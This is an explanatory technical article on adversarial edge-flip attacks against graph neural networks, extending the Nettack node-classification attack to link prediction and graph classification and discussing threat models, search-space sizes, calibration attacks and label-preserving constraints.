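# Adversarial attacks on link prediction and graph classification: extending the node-classification attack

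## Background: graph models and the attack on a node classifier

An adversarial attack on a graph model is a small, deliberate change to a graph that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, such as papers linked by citations, people by friendships, or atoms by bonds. A model trained on graphs might sort papers by subject, suggest new friends or classify molecules by function. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a credit model that takes a customer's contacts into account. A fraudster can easily improve his rating by connecting to people with good credit.

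Research on these attacks took off in 2018, mainly with models that label single nodes. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) left a definition of attacks on whole-graph classifiers out of their survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, on the grounds that it would look much the same and that most papers dealt with nodes. Judging how much stays the same requires a fairly detailed picture of the node attack.

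### Graphs and message passing

A graph with N nodes can be represented by an N × N adjacency matrix A, where the entry for nodes u and v is 1 if an edge joins them and 0 if not. An edge flip adds or deletes an edge, which changes an entry of A from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. In an undirected graph, A is symmetric, so each flip changes two entries. A second matrix, X, holds the node features, with one row per node. In citation data, a row usually has a 1 for each word the paper contains.

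Most possible edges are absent, so an attacker has far more edges to add than to delete. Cora, a standard citation dataset, has 2,708 papers and 5,429 links, about 0.15 per cent of all possible pairs.

A graph neural network (GNN) computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining it with its neighbours' vectors. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, fitted at least eight earlier designs into one scheme. In each round a node receives a message from every neighbour, adds the messages up, and updates its own vector from the sum and its old value. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, proposed the version that attackers have studied most, the graph convolutional network or GCN. One layer of it computes

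$$H' = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H\,W\right)$$

H holds the nodes' current vectors, which start as the features X. Ã is the adjacency matrix with 1s on its diagonal, so each node counts as its own neighbour, and D̃ holds each node's degree (its number of edges) plus one. W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. A node's new vector is computed from a weighted sum of its own vector and its neighbours' vectors, where the weight between nodes u and v is 1/√((degree of u + 1) × (degree of v + 1)).

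Suppose a graph has three nodes, each with a single number as its feature, and that W is 1 and σ is left out. Nodes 1 and 2 share an edge, and node 3 is connected to neither. An edge is then added between nodes 1 and 3.

| Node | Feature | Output before | Output after adding edge 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.00 | 1/3 + 1/√6 − 2/√6 = −0.07 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.00 | 1/2 + 1/√6 = 0.91 |
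| 3 | −2 | −2.00 | −2/2 + 1/√6 = −0.59 |

If the sign of the output determines the class, a single edge flip has changed node 1's predicted class. Node 2's output also changed, even though its edges stayed the same, because node 1 now has a higher degree and its message to node 2 has less weight.

A GCN usually has two layers, so its prediction for each node depends on everything within two steps of that node. A softmax function then turns the last layer's outputs into class probabilities.

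### Three tasks

In node classification, the input is one graph with labels on some of its nodes, and the output is a class for each unlabelled node. The setting is usually transductive, meaning that the unlabelled nodes, with their edges and features, are in the graph during training and only their labels are missing.

Link prediction takes the same kind of input. *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes its output as a binary prediction of whether an edge will exist between two given nodes. In practice, the model gives the pair a score. The edge may be missing from an incomplete record, or it may form later in a network that changes over time.

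Graph classification assigns one label to each of many separate graphs, for example one graph per molecule. The GNN computes node vectors as before, and a pooling step then combines them into a single vector for the whole graph. Gilmer's group called this step the readout. Its result must be the same whatever order the nodes are listed in. Test graphs are normally new to the model, which makes the setting inductive.

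### The node attack as an optimisation problem

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, gave the node attack the form that most later papers took over. The attacker fixes one target node, v₀, and wants the victim model, the trained model under test, to put it in the wrong class. The quantity to push down is the margin, the model's score for the right class minus its highest score for any wrong class. A positive margin means a correct answer, a negative one an error. Written as a maximisation, the problem is

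$$\max_{(A',X')}\ \max_{c\neq c_{\text{old}}}\ \ln Z^*_{v_0,c}-\ln Z^*_{v_0,c_{\text{old}}}$$

Here Z* holds the model's class probabilities on the changed graph (A′, X′), and c_old is the target's original class, either true or predicted by the model. The inner maximum lets the attacker use whichever wrong class is easiest to reach.

Two constraints limit the changes. The budget, Δ, caps their total number:

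$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i}|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}|+\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}|\le\Delta$$

Adding a word to one abstract counts as much toward the limit on changes as adding a citation, which is a convention more than a claim about how hard each change is to make. Under the other constraint, the attacker controls a set of attacker nodes and can change only their features and the edges that touch at least one of them. If the target is the only attacker node, the attack is direct. If the target is not in the set, Zügner and colleagues call the attack an influencer attack, in which the attacker edits other nodes and relies on message passing to carry the effect to the target.

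### Threat models

The asterisk on Z does not specify whether the model is trained before or after the attacker changes the graph. In an evasion attack, the victim model is already trained, and the attacker changes only its input. In a poisoning attack, the model trains on the changed data, so its weights depend on the attack. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, write both as one two-level problem. The attacker maximises the loss on the changed graph, using weights that minimise the training loss on a graph G′, which is the clean graph for evasion and the changed graph for poisoning.

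Zügner and colleagues regarded poisoning as the realistic case for node classification, since a transductive model trains on the graph that contains its test nodes. They still avoided solving the two-level problem directly; attacks that differentiate through training, using meta-gradients, came a year later. In a transductive setting, a model could look perfectly robust to evasion just by memorising the clean graph. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, therefore train on part of the graph and test on the whole. With separate graphs, as in graph classification, this problem mostly disappears and evasion is the natural starting point.

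Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the victim model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees at most its outputs. Dai and colleagues further divide black-box attackers into those who receive confidence scores, those who receive only the predicted label, and those who can query the model on some examples but must then attack others without further queries.

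Many papers add a grey-box level but define it differently. Jin and colleagues use it for an attacker who lacks the parameters but has the training data and labels, and can therefore train a surrogate, a model that stands in for the victim. They put the 2018 node attack in this class. Chen and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knows only the victim's architecture. Someone judging a robustness test should therefore check what the attacker was given and not rely on the "grey-box" label.

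Attacks also differ in their aim. A local attack aims at one chosen node, link or graph, while a global attack tries to lower performance over a whole test set. Papers on node classification usually call these "targeted" and "untargeted". For graph classifiers, though, Jin and colleagues use "targeted" for an attack that must produce one particular wrong label. "Class-targeted" is a better name for that kind of attack. The 2018 node attack is local but not class-targeted.

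### Why edges rule out plain gradient ascent

An attacker can compute how the loss changes with each pixel of an image, then change all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the loss. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) attributes the success of such methods to the continuous range of pixel colours. In an unweighted graph, each entry of the adjacency matrix must be 0 or 1. A step of gradient ascent would fill the matrix with small fractions, but an attacker on a social network can only add or remove whole friendships.

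Dai and colleagues assign each pair of nodes a coefficient, 1 if an edge connects them and 0 if not, and differentiate the loss with respect to these coefficients. This gives a gradient for every possible edge change, including the addition of new edges. But the attacker can make only a few changes, and each must add or delete a whole edge, so choosing which ones to make is a combinatorial problem. Their white-box method greedily picks the pair with the largest gradient magnitude and adds or deletes the edge according to the gradient's sign.

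The slope can mispredict the effect of a flip because it describes tiny changes, while a flip is a jump from 0 to 1. In the three-node example, the slope of node 1's output with respect to the missing edge 1–3 is −1.79, but adding the edge changes the output by −1.07. If node 3's feature is 0.6 instead of −2, the slope is +0.05 and the actual change is −0.01, so even the sign is wrong. The new edge brings in node 3's message but also raises the degrees at both ends, which shrinks the weights, and these effects grow at different rates.

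Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against actual changes in loss and found the same thing, with some gradients having the opposite sign to the actual change. Akhondzadeh and colleagues show that flips can also interact. In some cases, two flips would each lower the loss alone but raise it together, which the gradients for single flips cannot reveal.

Several attacks get around this. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* uses integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path of intermediate values instead of measuring it at one point. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) let every flip variable take any value between 0 and 1 and run gradient descent on an attack loss. After each step, they project the values back to the nearest point within the budget. At the end, they treat the values as probabilities, draw several random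 sets of whole flips, and keep the most damaging set within the budget. Akhondzadeh and colleagues use no gradients. They keep a population of candidate flip sets, recombine and mutate the best ones, and score each by the victim's actual accuracy. On average, this lowered accuracy about 11 per cent further than the best earlier attack did, so the gradient methods had evidently missed much more damaging sets of flips.

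### Nettack, step by step

Zügner and colleagues chose yet another way, which was to simplify the model until they could compute the exact effect of each flip. Their algorithm, Nettack, starts by training a surrogate on the clean graph. It is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function between the layers, so that the two weight matrices merge into one, W, and the class scores become

$$\hat A^2 X W,\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}$$

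The softmax can also be dropped, because it shifts all of a node's log-probabilities by the same amount and the attack uses only the difference between two of them. The surrogate loss for the target is then the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the original class. When this loss is above zero, the surrogate misclassifies the target.

Next the algorithm lists every edge flip and feature change possible through the attacker nodes. It removes any that would make the graph look unnatural, including edge flips that fail a statistical test on the degree distribution. Then it scores each remaining change by the surrogate loss after that change alone.

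Doing this for edges takes little computation because the target's scores depend on only one row of Â², and in a two-layer model that row is zero outside the target's two-step neighbourhood. Zügner and colleagues derive a formula that updates each entry of the row in constant time after a flip, without multiplying the matrices again. For features, the surrogate is linear in X when the competing class is held fixed, so the gradient gives the exact effect of switching a feature on or off.

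The algorithm then makes the single edge or feature change with the highest score and repeats the process on the changed graph until it has used up the budget. This greedy search can miss a pair of changes that would only work together, but trying every combination is infeasible. On a graph of 2,810 nodes, a direct attack with five edge flips has more than 10¹⁵ possible sets of flips, while the greedy method scores about 14,000 candidates.

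Direct and influencer attacks use the same loop but different lists of candidate changes. In a direct attack, every edge flip has the target at one end. For the influencer attack, Zügner and colleagues picked five random neighbours of the target as attacker nodes. Changing a neighbour's words or citations alters the message it passes to the target, but the target also receives its own features and its other neighbours' messages, which the attacker mostly cannot change.

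Finally, the victim model trains on the changed graph. The algorithm never used that model, so every success is a case of transfer, meaning that changes computed on one model also work on another.

### Results in 2018 and since

The experiments used the citation graphs Cora-ML and Citeseer and the political blog network PolBlogs. Zügner and colleagues chose 40 targets from the test nodes that the surrogate classified correctly: the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and twenty at random. They repeated this over five random splits of the data. The attack budget for each target was the node's degree plus two. The table gives the share of targets that a GCN retrained after the attack still classified correctly.

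| Graph | No attack | Nettack, direct | Nettack, through neighbours | Gradient-sign attack | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Citeseer | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| PolBlogs | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

The random baseline connects the target to randomly chosen nodes of other classes. The changes also worked on models quite different from the surrogate. On Cora-ML, accuracy on the targets fell from 0.84 to 0.17 for column networks, another kind of GNN, and from 0.82 to 0.02 for DeepWalk, which learns node vectors without using labels. A direct attack still did considerable damage when the algorithm had access to only the tenth of the graph nearest the target.

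These results made the paper famous, but they depend on a generous budget. In a citation graph, a paper with four links gets six changes, enough to cut all four and add two false ones. With that budget, even random edges reduced the model's correct answers on the citation graphs by about a third. Indirect attacks were much weaker and had little effect on PolBlogs.

Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, reran the 2018 attack Nettack and six others in more than 453,000 experiments, tuning the victim models on validation data as a practitioner would. One edge flip from Nettack made a GCN misclassify 30 per cent of the targets on Cora under evasion and 33 per cent under poisoning. With budgets of two to five flips, Nettack was the strongest evasion attack in 36 of 48 comparisons on homophilic graphs, where linked nodes tend to share a class.

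It did not hold on heterophilic graphs, where links tend to join nodes of different classes. Nettack came second to last on average on these graphs. On Squirrel, one of the two such datasets, a single flip chosen by Nettack made a GCN misclassify under 2 per cent of targets, compared with 25 per cent for a naive baseline that picks edges by degree and features. The best attack was FGA, which greedily flips the pair with the largest gradient. Edge gradients may be unreliable, but ranking candidate flips by gradient can still work better than ranking them by exact scores from a simplified surrogate.

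Ngo and colleagues also object to the selection of 40 targets that became a de facto standard, because it ignores degree and so tends to leave out well-connected nodes. In their tests, the attacks made undefended models misclassify only 5 to 28 per cent of high-degree nodes. Zügner and colleagues had reported near-total success on such nodes, with the attack failing on only 5 per cent of those above degree 100. Much of that gap probably comes from the attack budget. Zügner and colleagues' budget grew with degree, allowing 102 changes for a node with 100 edges, whereas the benchmark never allowed more than five.

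Graph size also limits these attacks. On a citation graph of 169,343 papers, only three of the seven finished within 120 hours of computing, and Nettack was not one of them.

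## Restating the objective and the search space for links and whole graphs

An attack on link prediction or graph classification can keep the form of the node-classification attack. The attacker still flips a few edges, within a budget, to increase some quantity until the model's prediction changes. But that quantity, the flips worth trying and the data needed to find them are different.

### One notation for the three attacks

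*Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020) covers node and graph classifiers together by writing the graph's structure as a binary vector s and holding the node features fixed. If s has one entry for each pair of nodes, 1 for an edge and 0 for none, the same vector works for link prediction. With s′ for the structure after the attack, all three local attacks have the form

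$$\max_{s'}\ L(s')\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \lVert s'-s\rVert_0\le\Delta$$

where the left side of the constraint counts the entries that differ, so each edge flip counts once. Only L depends on the task:

$$L_{\text{node}}(s')=\max_{c\neq y}\ \ln p_c(v;s')-\ln p_y(v;s')$$

$$L_{\text{link}}(s')=\ln\big(1-p(u,v;s')\big)-\ln p(u,v;s')$$

$$L_{\text{graph}}(s')=\max_{c\neq y}\ \ln p_c(s')-\ln p_y(s')$$

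Here y is the original class of the node or graph, and p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. The model's score for a link between nodes u and v is p(u,v), which lies between 0 and 1. The link formula applies when the model originally predicts a link. When it originally predicts no link, the two terms swap places. In each case, the prediction has changed once L is above zero, provided the link predictor uses a threshold of 0.5.

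Zügner and colleagues used the node objective. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (Wan, Kenlay and colleagues, 2021) uses the graph objective for GRABNEL, an attack that only queries the victim model. The class-targeted version of the graph objective drops the maximum and fixes c at the class the attacker wants. The node and graph formulas are identical except that the graph formula has no v.

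The link formula looks different from the loss in the literature. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Link Prediction Adversarial Attack*, maximise the cross-entropy of the target link,

$$-wY\ln p-(1-Y)\ln(1-p)$$

where Y is 1 if the link really exists and 0 if not, and w is a weight that makes up for the rarity of links in the training data. For one target link the difference is cosmetic. There are only two possible answers, so the cross-entropy rises exactly when the margin rises, and a constant weight does not alter the ranking of the candidate flips.

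With three or more classes, cross-entropy and margin losses can favour different flips. Suppose the first class is correct, and one flip gives class probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 while another gives 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The cross-entropy is higher after the first flip (0.92 against 0.80), although the model still predicts the correct class. The margin loss is higher after the second flip, which changes the prediction. *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2022) allows either kind of loss, so anyone comparing two attacks on a multi-class model should check which loss each attack used.

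Some papers instead define success with an indicator, which is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. For nodes and graphs, Dai and colleagues count any prediction that differs from the true label as a success. For links, Chen and colleagues' formula counts any prediction that differs from the model's earlier one. If the model was already wrong about a target, the attacker succeeds under the first definition without changing anything, but under the second he has to correct the model's mistake. Wan and colleagues avoid this problem by attacking only graphs that the model classified correctly.

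The tasks also differ when the attacker has many targets. *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* writes the objective as a sum over N graphs, each with its own budget. If the model is already trained, changing one graph doesn't affect the model's prediction for another, so the sum splits into N separate local attacks. The sum doesn't split this way for nodes or links in one shared graph, because a flip that helps against one target may hurt against another, and all the flips share one budget.

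### What the attacker needs

To evaluate any of the three objectives, the attacker needs a model that gives probabilities or scores, and the answer that the attack is meant to overturn. The model's original prediction can often replace the true label as that answer. An attacker who can't use the victim model has to train a surrogate, and the tasks differ more in this step.

| | Node | Link | Whole graph |
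|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to overturn | Class of one node | Link or no link | Class of one graph |
| Data for training a surrogate | The graph and the classes of some of its nodes | The graph | Other graphs and their classes |
| Does the attacked graph contain these data? | Yes, if it comes with some node labels | Yes | No |

Link prediction is the easiest case. Chen and colleagues attack a graph auto-encoder, in which a two-layer GCN computes a vector z for each node and the score of a pair is

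$$p(u,v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_u\cdot z_v}}$$

This model learns to reproduce the graph's own adjacency matrix, so the edges serve as the labels. Anyone who can see the graph can train such a model, use it to choose edge flips, and then try those flips on other link predictors.

With this score, L_link is −z_u·z_v. To hide a link, the attacker has to make the inner product of the two vectors negative. Moving either vector or both can do this, whereas only one node's output matters in the node attack.

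### Counting the candidate flips

A graph with n nodes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair is a possible flip. Cora has 2,708 papers, so it has 3,665,278 possible flips. The table shows how many remain if the attacker edits only near the target, and how many there are in a small graph of the kind that graph classifiers often take as input.

| Pairs the attacker may flip | Number | Ways to choose three |
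|---|---|---|
| Any pair among 2,708 nodes | 3,665,278 | about 8.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Pairs that include the target node | 2,707 | about 3.3 billion |
| Pairs that include either end of the target link | 5,412 | about 26.4 billion |
| Pairs that include one chosen end of the target link | 2,706 | about 3.3 billion |
| Any pair among 30 nodes | 435 | 13,624,345 |

The two link rows exclude the target link. Chen and colleagues exclude it by definition, because their attacker may delete only links visible to the model and add only links that do not really exist, whereas the target is a real link hidden from the model. The exclusion also makes sense for testing, since an attacker who could edit the target link would be changing the fact that the model is supposed to predict.

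An attacker who may flip any pair of nodes in a 30-node graph has fewer candidates than one who may flip only the links of a single paper in Cora. Someone testing their own model could try all 435 single flips and all 94,395 sets of two to find the worst case for those budgets. Trying every set of three takes 13.6 million evaluations per graph, which is a lot for a whole test set. A greedy search that picks three flips one at a time needs only about 1,300.

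Dai and colleagues ran an exhaustive check of this kind on node classifiers. The attacker could delete one edge within two steps of the target, which left very few candidates. On Cora, the best possible deletion lowered accuracy from 81.0 to 70.7 per cent, and their gradient attack lowered it to 71.3. Random deletion lowered it only to 78.5, so the choice of edge mattered, and the gradient attack did nearly as well as exhaustive search.

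Graph size varies a lot between datasets. In the four standard collections that Wan and colleagues attacked, the average graph size ranged from 13 to 509 nodes. A 13-node graph has 78 pairs of nodes, while a 509-node graph has 129,286. They give the number of possible sets of Δ flips as n² choose Δ, which counts every pair in both orders and also pairs each node with itself. For three flips in a 30-node graph, this formula gives 121 million sets, nearly nine times the correct number.

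An attacker must choose both ends of an edge, so the number of candidate pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes, n. Dai and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker picks one end and then the other, so it scores roughly 2n nodes per flip instead of every pair. On Cora that would mean about 5,400 scores instead of 3.7 million. The method works for both node and graph classification, but it requires a learned estimate of how good the first end is before it picks the second.

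### Which flips can affect the answer

A linear two-layer GCN computes Â²XW, and the rows of Â² show which parts of a graph can affect a prediction. A node's class scores depend on one row, a link's score depends on the two rows for its endpoints, and a whole graph's label depends on all the rows. Restoring the nonlinear function between the layers does not let more distant nodes affect the prediction.

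For a target node v, the row is zero for every node more than two steps away. But flips that leave this neighbourhood unchanged can still matter, because a GCN weights messages by node degrees. If the attacker links a node w, two steps from v, to a remote node x, no message from x can reach v in two layers, but w's message now gets less weight. In a GCN, a flip can therefore affect the target if at least one end is within two steps of it. Some GNNs, such as the graph isomorphism network (GIN), add up messages without dividing by degrees. With two such layers, a flip can affect the target only if at least one end is the target or one of its neighbours.

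For example, a node in a Cora-sized graph might have four neighbours and 40 nodes within two steps, counting itself. Against the GCN, changing any of 107,500 pairs could alter the node's scores, which is 2.9 per cent of all pairs. Against the model that only adds, the number is 13,525, or 0.4 per cent. Both numbers are much larger than the 2,707 pairs that include the target, and an influencer attack can use the extra pairs.

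A target link has two such neighbourhoods, so at most about twice as many pairs can affect its score. Chen and colleagues distinguish an unlimited attack, which may flip any pair, from a single-node attack, which may flip only pairs at one end of the target link. Their example of a single-node attack is a fraudster who changes only his own links so that the system will recommend him to a stranger. They also observe that successful unlimited attacks usually flip links at u or v, so a tester who considers only the 5,412 pairs probably misses little.

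There is no such shortcut for a whole graph. Pooling combines the vectors of all the nodes, so a flip anywhere can change the result, though not every flip will. Wan and colleagues' GCN uses max pooling, which keeps only the highest value in each position across all the node vectors. If a flip changes only values below the maximum, and they stay below it, the pooled vector stays the same. The attacker can't tell this from the flip's position in the graph and has to compute the node vectors.

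An attacker targeting a node label can begin with that node's edges, but a graph label gives no such starting point because it belongs to no particular node. The learned attacker built by Dai and colleagues reflects this difference. Against a node classifier, its summary of the current graph consists of the target's vector and the sum of the vectors in the target's neighbourhood. Against a graph classifier, the summary is the sum over all the nodes. Jin and colleagues likewise divide attacks into direct and influencer attacks only for nodes. The division has no obvious meaning when the target is the whole graph.

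An attacker can still find a good place to search by trial and error. Wan and colleagues found that the harmful flips in a graph tend to lie close together and often share an end node, so an attacker who finds one promising flip can look for the next one nearby.

### Why node attacks do not carry over directly

Wan and colleagues give two reasons why earlier node attacks cannot be applied directly to graph classification. Nettack needs a surrogate model, but they argue that the attacker has no access to the victim's training graphs or their labels, so cannot train a similar surrogate. DICE is a heuristic that deletes edges between nodes of the same class and adds edges between nodes of different classes. In graph classification only the whole graph has a label, so the attacker has no node classes to compare.

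Whether an attacker can train a surrogate depends on what data he has. A transductive node classifier trains on the same graph that the attacker edits, so an attacker who sees that graph and its known labels has the training set. He can train a surrogate on it, which *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) describes as common practice among attackers with limited knowledge. An attacker who has only a single molecule to disguise has no comparable training set, because he can't learn from that molecule what other molecules or classes the victim model was trained on.

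Still, this is a fact about the attacker's access more than about graph classification. Wan and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who can query the model but cannot see its parameters or its training data. Under other assumptions the argument weakens or disappears:

- A white-box attacker does not need a surrogate, because he can compute the loss on the victim itself.
- A grey-box attacker who has the training graphs and their labels can train a surrogate just as Nettack does. Wan and colleagues themselves mention an earlier attack on hierarchical pooling networks that works this way, and object that it needs the training data.
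- An attacker with similar graphs from elsewhere can train on those. For molecules and proteins, public collections exist, and the ones in Wan and colleagues' experiments are free to download. How well the changes would transfer is a question for experiment.
- A black-box attacker with enough queries can use the victim's answers as labels. GRABNEL does something narrower. It fits a simple regression that predicts the attack loss for altered versions of one graph, which takes far less data than learning to classify graphs in general.

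The argument holds fully only for an outsider who has no relevant data and can make few or no queries. It does not apply to developers testing their own models, because they have the parameters and the training graphs. The claim that "Nettack does not work on graph classifiers" is therefore not a reason for them to leave out surrogate attacks.

The mathematics of Nettack is not the obstacle either. With a linear two-layer surrogate and average pooling, the class scores of a whole graph are

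$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\hat A^2XW$$

where **1** is a column of ones that adds up the rows. A flip between m and n′ changes Â only in the rows and columns of those two nodes, so the attacker can update this sum exactly without multiplying the full matrices again. For a link predictor with inner-product scores, he can apply Zügner and colleagues' update to two rows instead of one. Max pooling breaks the simple formula for graphs, because the largest value is not a linear function of the node vectors. The surrogate would then have to use a different pooling step from the victim's, and the changes might transfer less well.

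More access does not easily solve the lack of node labels, because the labels do not exist for anyone. Many graphs have node attributes, such as atom type, but there is no general reason why joining two different atoms should change a molecule's class. DICE, however, does not need labels. The original method was designed to hide a community in a network, and Chen and colleagues adapted it to links without using node labels. Their version needs a location, which the target link provides, and it deletes links at either end of the target and connects those ends to distant nodes.

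To attack a whole graph, an attacker could compute communities from the edges, then delete edges inside them and add edges between them. Wan and colleagues' examples suggest that this heuristic could help against one model and be counterproductive against another. On graphs of film collaborations, successful attacks on a GCN tended to break up or merge communities in this way, while successful attacks on a GIN tended to add edges inside communities and delete edges between them.

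### Whether differentiability is enough

An opposing view is that the task hardly matters. If the model gives class probabilities and the attacker can differentiate them with respect to the adjacency matrix, he can rank edge flips by gradient whether the probabilities belong to a node or a graph. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this claim for an unusual attack that changes a model's confidence without changing its prediction.

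The attack targets calibration. In a well-calibrated model, about 80 per cent of the answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. An attacker who widens this gap can do harm without lowering accuracy. In Dang and colleagues' example, a fraudster lowers his fraud score from 99 to 60 per cent. The system still labels him a fraud, but a person now has to review the case.

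In the overconfidence version, the attacker minimises 1 − p_k, where k is the predicted class. For underconfidence, the obvious objective is to shrink the gap between the two most likely classes. Dang and colleagues found that this works poorly. With seven classes, two probabilities of 0.5 have no gap between them, yet the model is still far from undecided among all seven. They therefore minimise the distance from a uniform distribution over the C classes,

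$$\sum_{k=1}^{C}p_k\ln(C\,p_k)$$

which is zero when every class has probability 1/C.

Keeping the label is the hard part, because a single edge flip can push the second most likely class past the first. The attack multiplies each flip's gradient score by a term that estimates whether the original class would stay ahead. If the label changes anyway, the attack switches to a loss that brings the original class back. It uses beam search, keeping several altered graphs at each step instead of following one greedy path. The attacker is white-box and may flip only edges at the target node.

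On Cora, with a GCN calibrated with temperature scaling, a standard method, the full underconfidence attack produced an ECE of 0.089, compared with 0.048 for the simple version. On PubMed, another citation graph, the figures were 0.135 and 0.074. In a separate comparison, random flips at the target lowered confidence by 0.237, about two thirds of the 0.364 reduction from the full attack.

Dang and colleagues also analyze a perfect attack and conclude that more accurate models are more vulnerable. If an underconfidence attack lowers every confidence to 1/K, where K is the number of classes, without changing the predictions, the gap between accuracy and confidence is the accuracy minus 1/K, which grows with accuracy. The same arithmetic would hold for graphs. Their formula for overconfidence, ((K − 2) × accuracy + 1)/K, can't be right in general. It gives an error of (K − 1)/K for a model that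 is always correct and fully confident, but such a model is perfectly calibrated.

Dang and colleagues discuss graph classification in a few lines of an appendix, where they state the two requirements and conclude that the method extends naturally. They report experimental results only for node classification.

The node-classification attack considers only edges at the target node. A graph classifier has no target node, so the attacker would have to score every pair of nodes, which is easy for 30 nodes and slower for 500. Many graph classification tasks also have only two classes. In that case, the uniform objective ranks flips in the same order as the simple gap it replaced, so any advantage would have to come from other parts of the method. The classifier may also not be fully differentiable. Graph U-Net, one of the models that Wan and colleagues attacked, keeps only the highest-scoring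 nodes when it pools, and the gradient doesn't capture the effect of a flip that changes which nodes are kept.

Better evidence comes from gradient attacks run on graph classifiers. Dai and colleagues found that their attack was weak against these classifiers, and attributed this partly to pooling. Wan and colleagues used a similar white-box method as a baseline, with mixed results. The table shows the accuracy of a GCN on two of their datasets, COLLAB (scientific collaborations) and PROTEINS.

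| Attack | COLLAB | PROTEINS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 71.7% |
| Random search | 67.0% | 19.5% |
| Gradient | 36.7% | 50.6% |
| GRABNEL | 35.4% | 10.8% |

On COLLAB, the gradient attack did nearly as well as GRABNEL. On PROTEINS it did much worse than random search, even though it had full access to the model. Random search had the advantage of trying up to 40 altered graphs for each flip in the budget and checking the model's output every time, but a gradient attacker with the same access could also have checked candidates this way. The same method applies to any differentiable model in the sense that the gradients exist and sometimes work very well. However, a tester who relied on them alone would have judged the PROTEINS model far more robust than it was.

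## Setting the budget and keeping the right answer unchanged

The formulas so far let the attacker make up to Δ flips and count the attack as a success once the prediction changes, but they omit the condition that the right answer must stay the same. If the flips change the right answer too, a model that changes its prediction has made no mistake.

How easily that happens depends on what the label describes. A paper's subject comes from its text, so a false citation does not change it, and a rumour is true or false regardless of which accounts repeat it. In such cases the graph is only evidence about the label, whereas a molecule's graph describes the labelled object itself. With hydrogen atoms left out, ethanol's graph is a chain of two carbons and an oxygen, C–C–O. If an attacker deletes the edge between the carbons and connects the first carbon to the oxygen, the graph becomes C–O–C, which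 is dimethyl ether. Ethanol is a liquid at room temperature and dimethyl ether is a gas, so a classifier that changes its answer from "liquid" to "gas" after these two flips is right both times.

### Two definitions of an allowed change

Dai and colleagues write the missing condition as an indicator that is 1 if the original and changed graphs are equivalent for the classification task and 0 otherwise. They define the indicator in two ways.

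The first definition assumes a gold-standard classifier, f*, and allows a change to the graph only if f* gives the same label before and after. Most real tasks have no such classifier, but some artificial ones do. For example, a short program can count the connected components of a random graph. A check that is too slow for everyday use, such as a simulation or an expert's judgement, could also serve as f* on a sample of attacked graphs.

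The second definition is for cases where no reference classifier is available. It allows only a small number of edits within a neighbourhood:

$$|(E\setminus\tilde E)\cup(\tilde E\setminus E)|<m\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tilde E\subseteq\mathcal N(G,b)$$

Here E and Ẽ are the sets of edges before and after the attack, and 𝒩(G, b) contains every pair of nodes at most b steps apart in the original graph. Dai and colleagues have a friendship network in mind, where it would look suspicious to add or delete many friends in a short time, or to befriend someone with no friends in common. The rule excludes both when b = 2. If the attacker proposes a forbidden flip, the classifier ignores it. Dai and colleagues describe m as the maximum number of edits, but the formula requires fewer than m, so two implementations with the same m may differ by one flip.

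When a label describes the whole structure, this rule can allow changes that alter the label and forbid changes that don't. Deleting the only edge that joins two halves of a graph takes one flip and creates no new edges, but it changes the number of connected components. Adding twenty edges within one component would exceed most budgets but leave that number unchanged.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, turned the first definition into a measurement for node classifiers. With f for the victim model and g for the reference classifier, a changed graph is adversarial only if

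- f and g agree on the original graph,
- g gives the same answer on the changed graph, and
- f gives a different one.

The first requirement excludes targets that the model already gets wrong. The same definition works for links and whole graphs, provided someone can supply g.

Gosch and colleagues generated the graphs themselves, so they could calculate each node's most likely class exactly. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes, with an edge probability of 0.63 per cent within a class and 0.15 per cent between classes. The node features came from two overlapping normal distributions. The researchers connected each target node to nodes of the other class and checked whether its most likely class had changed. The table shows the results for graphs in which the features alone give 68.4 per cent accuracy, and features and edges together give 91.7 per cent.

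| Edges added at the target | Targets whose most likely class changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 25.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% |
| 4 | 66.6% |
| The target's degree | 55.4% |
| The target's degree plus two | 99.4% |

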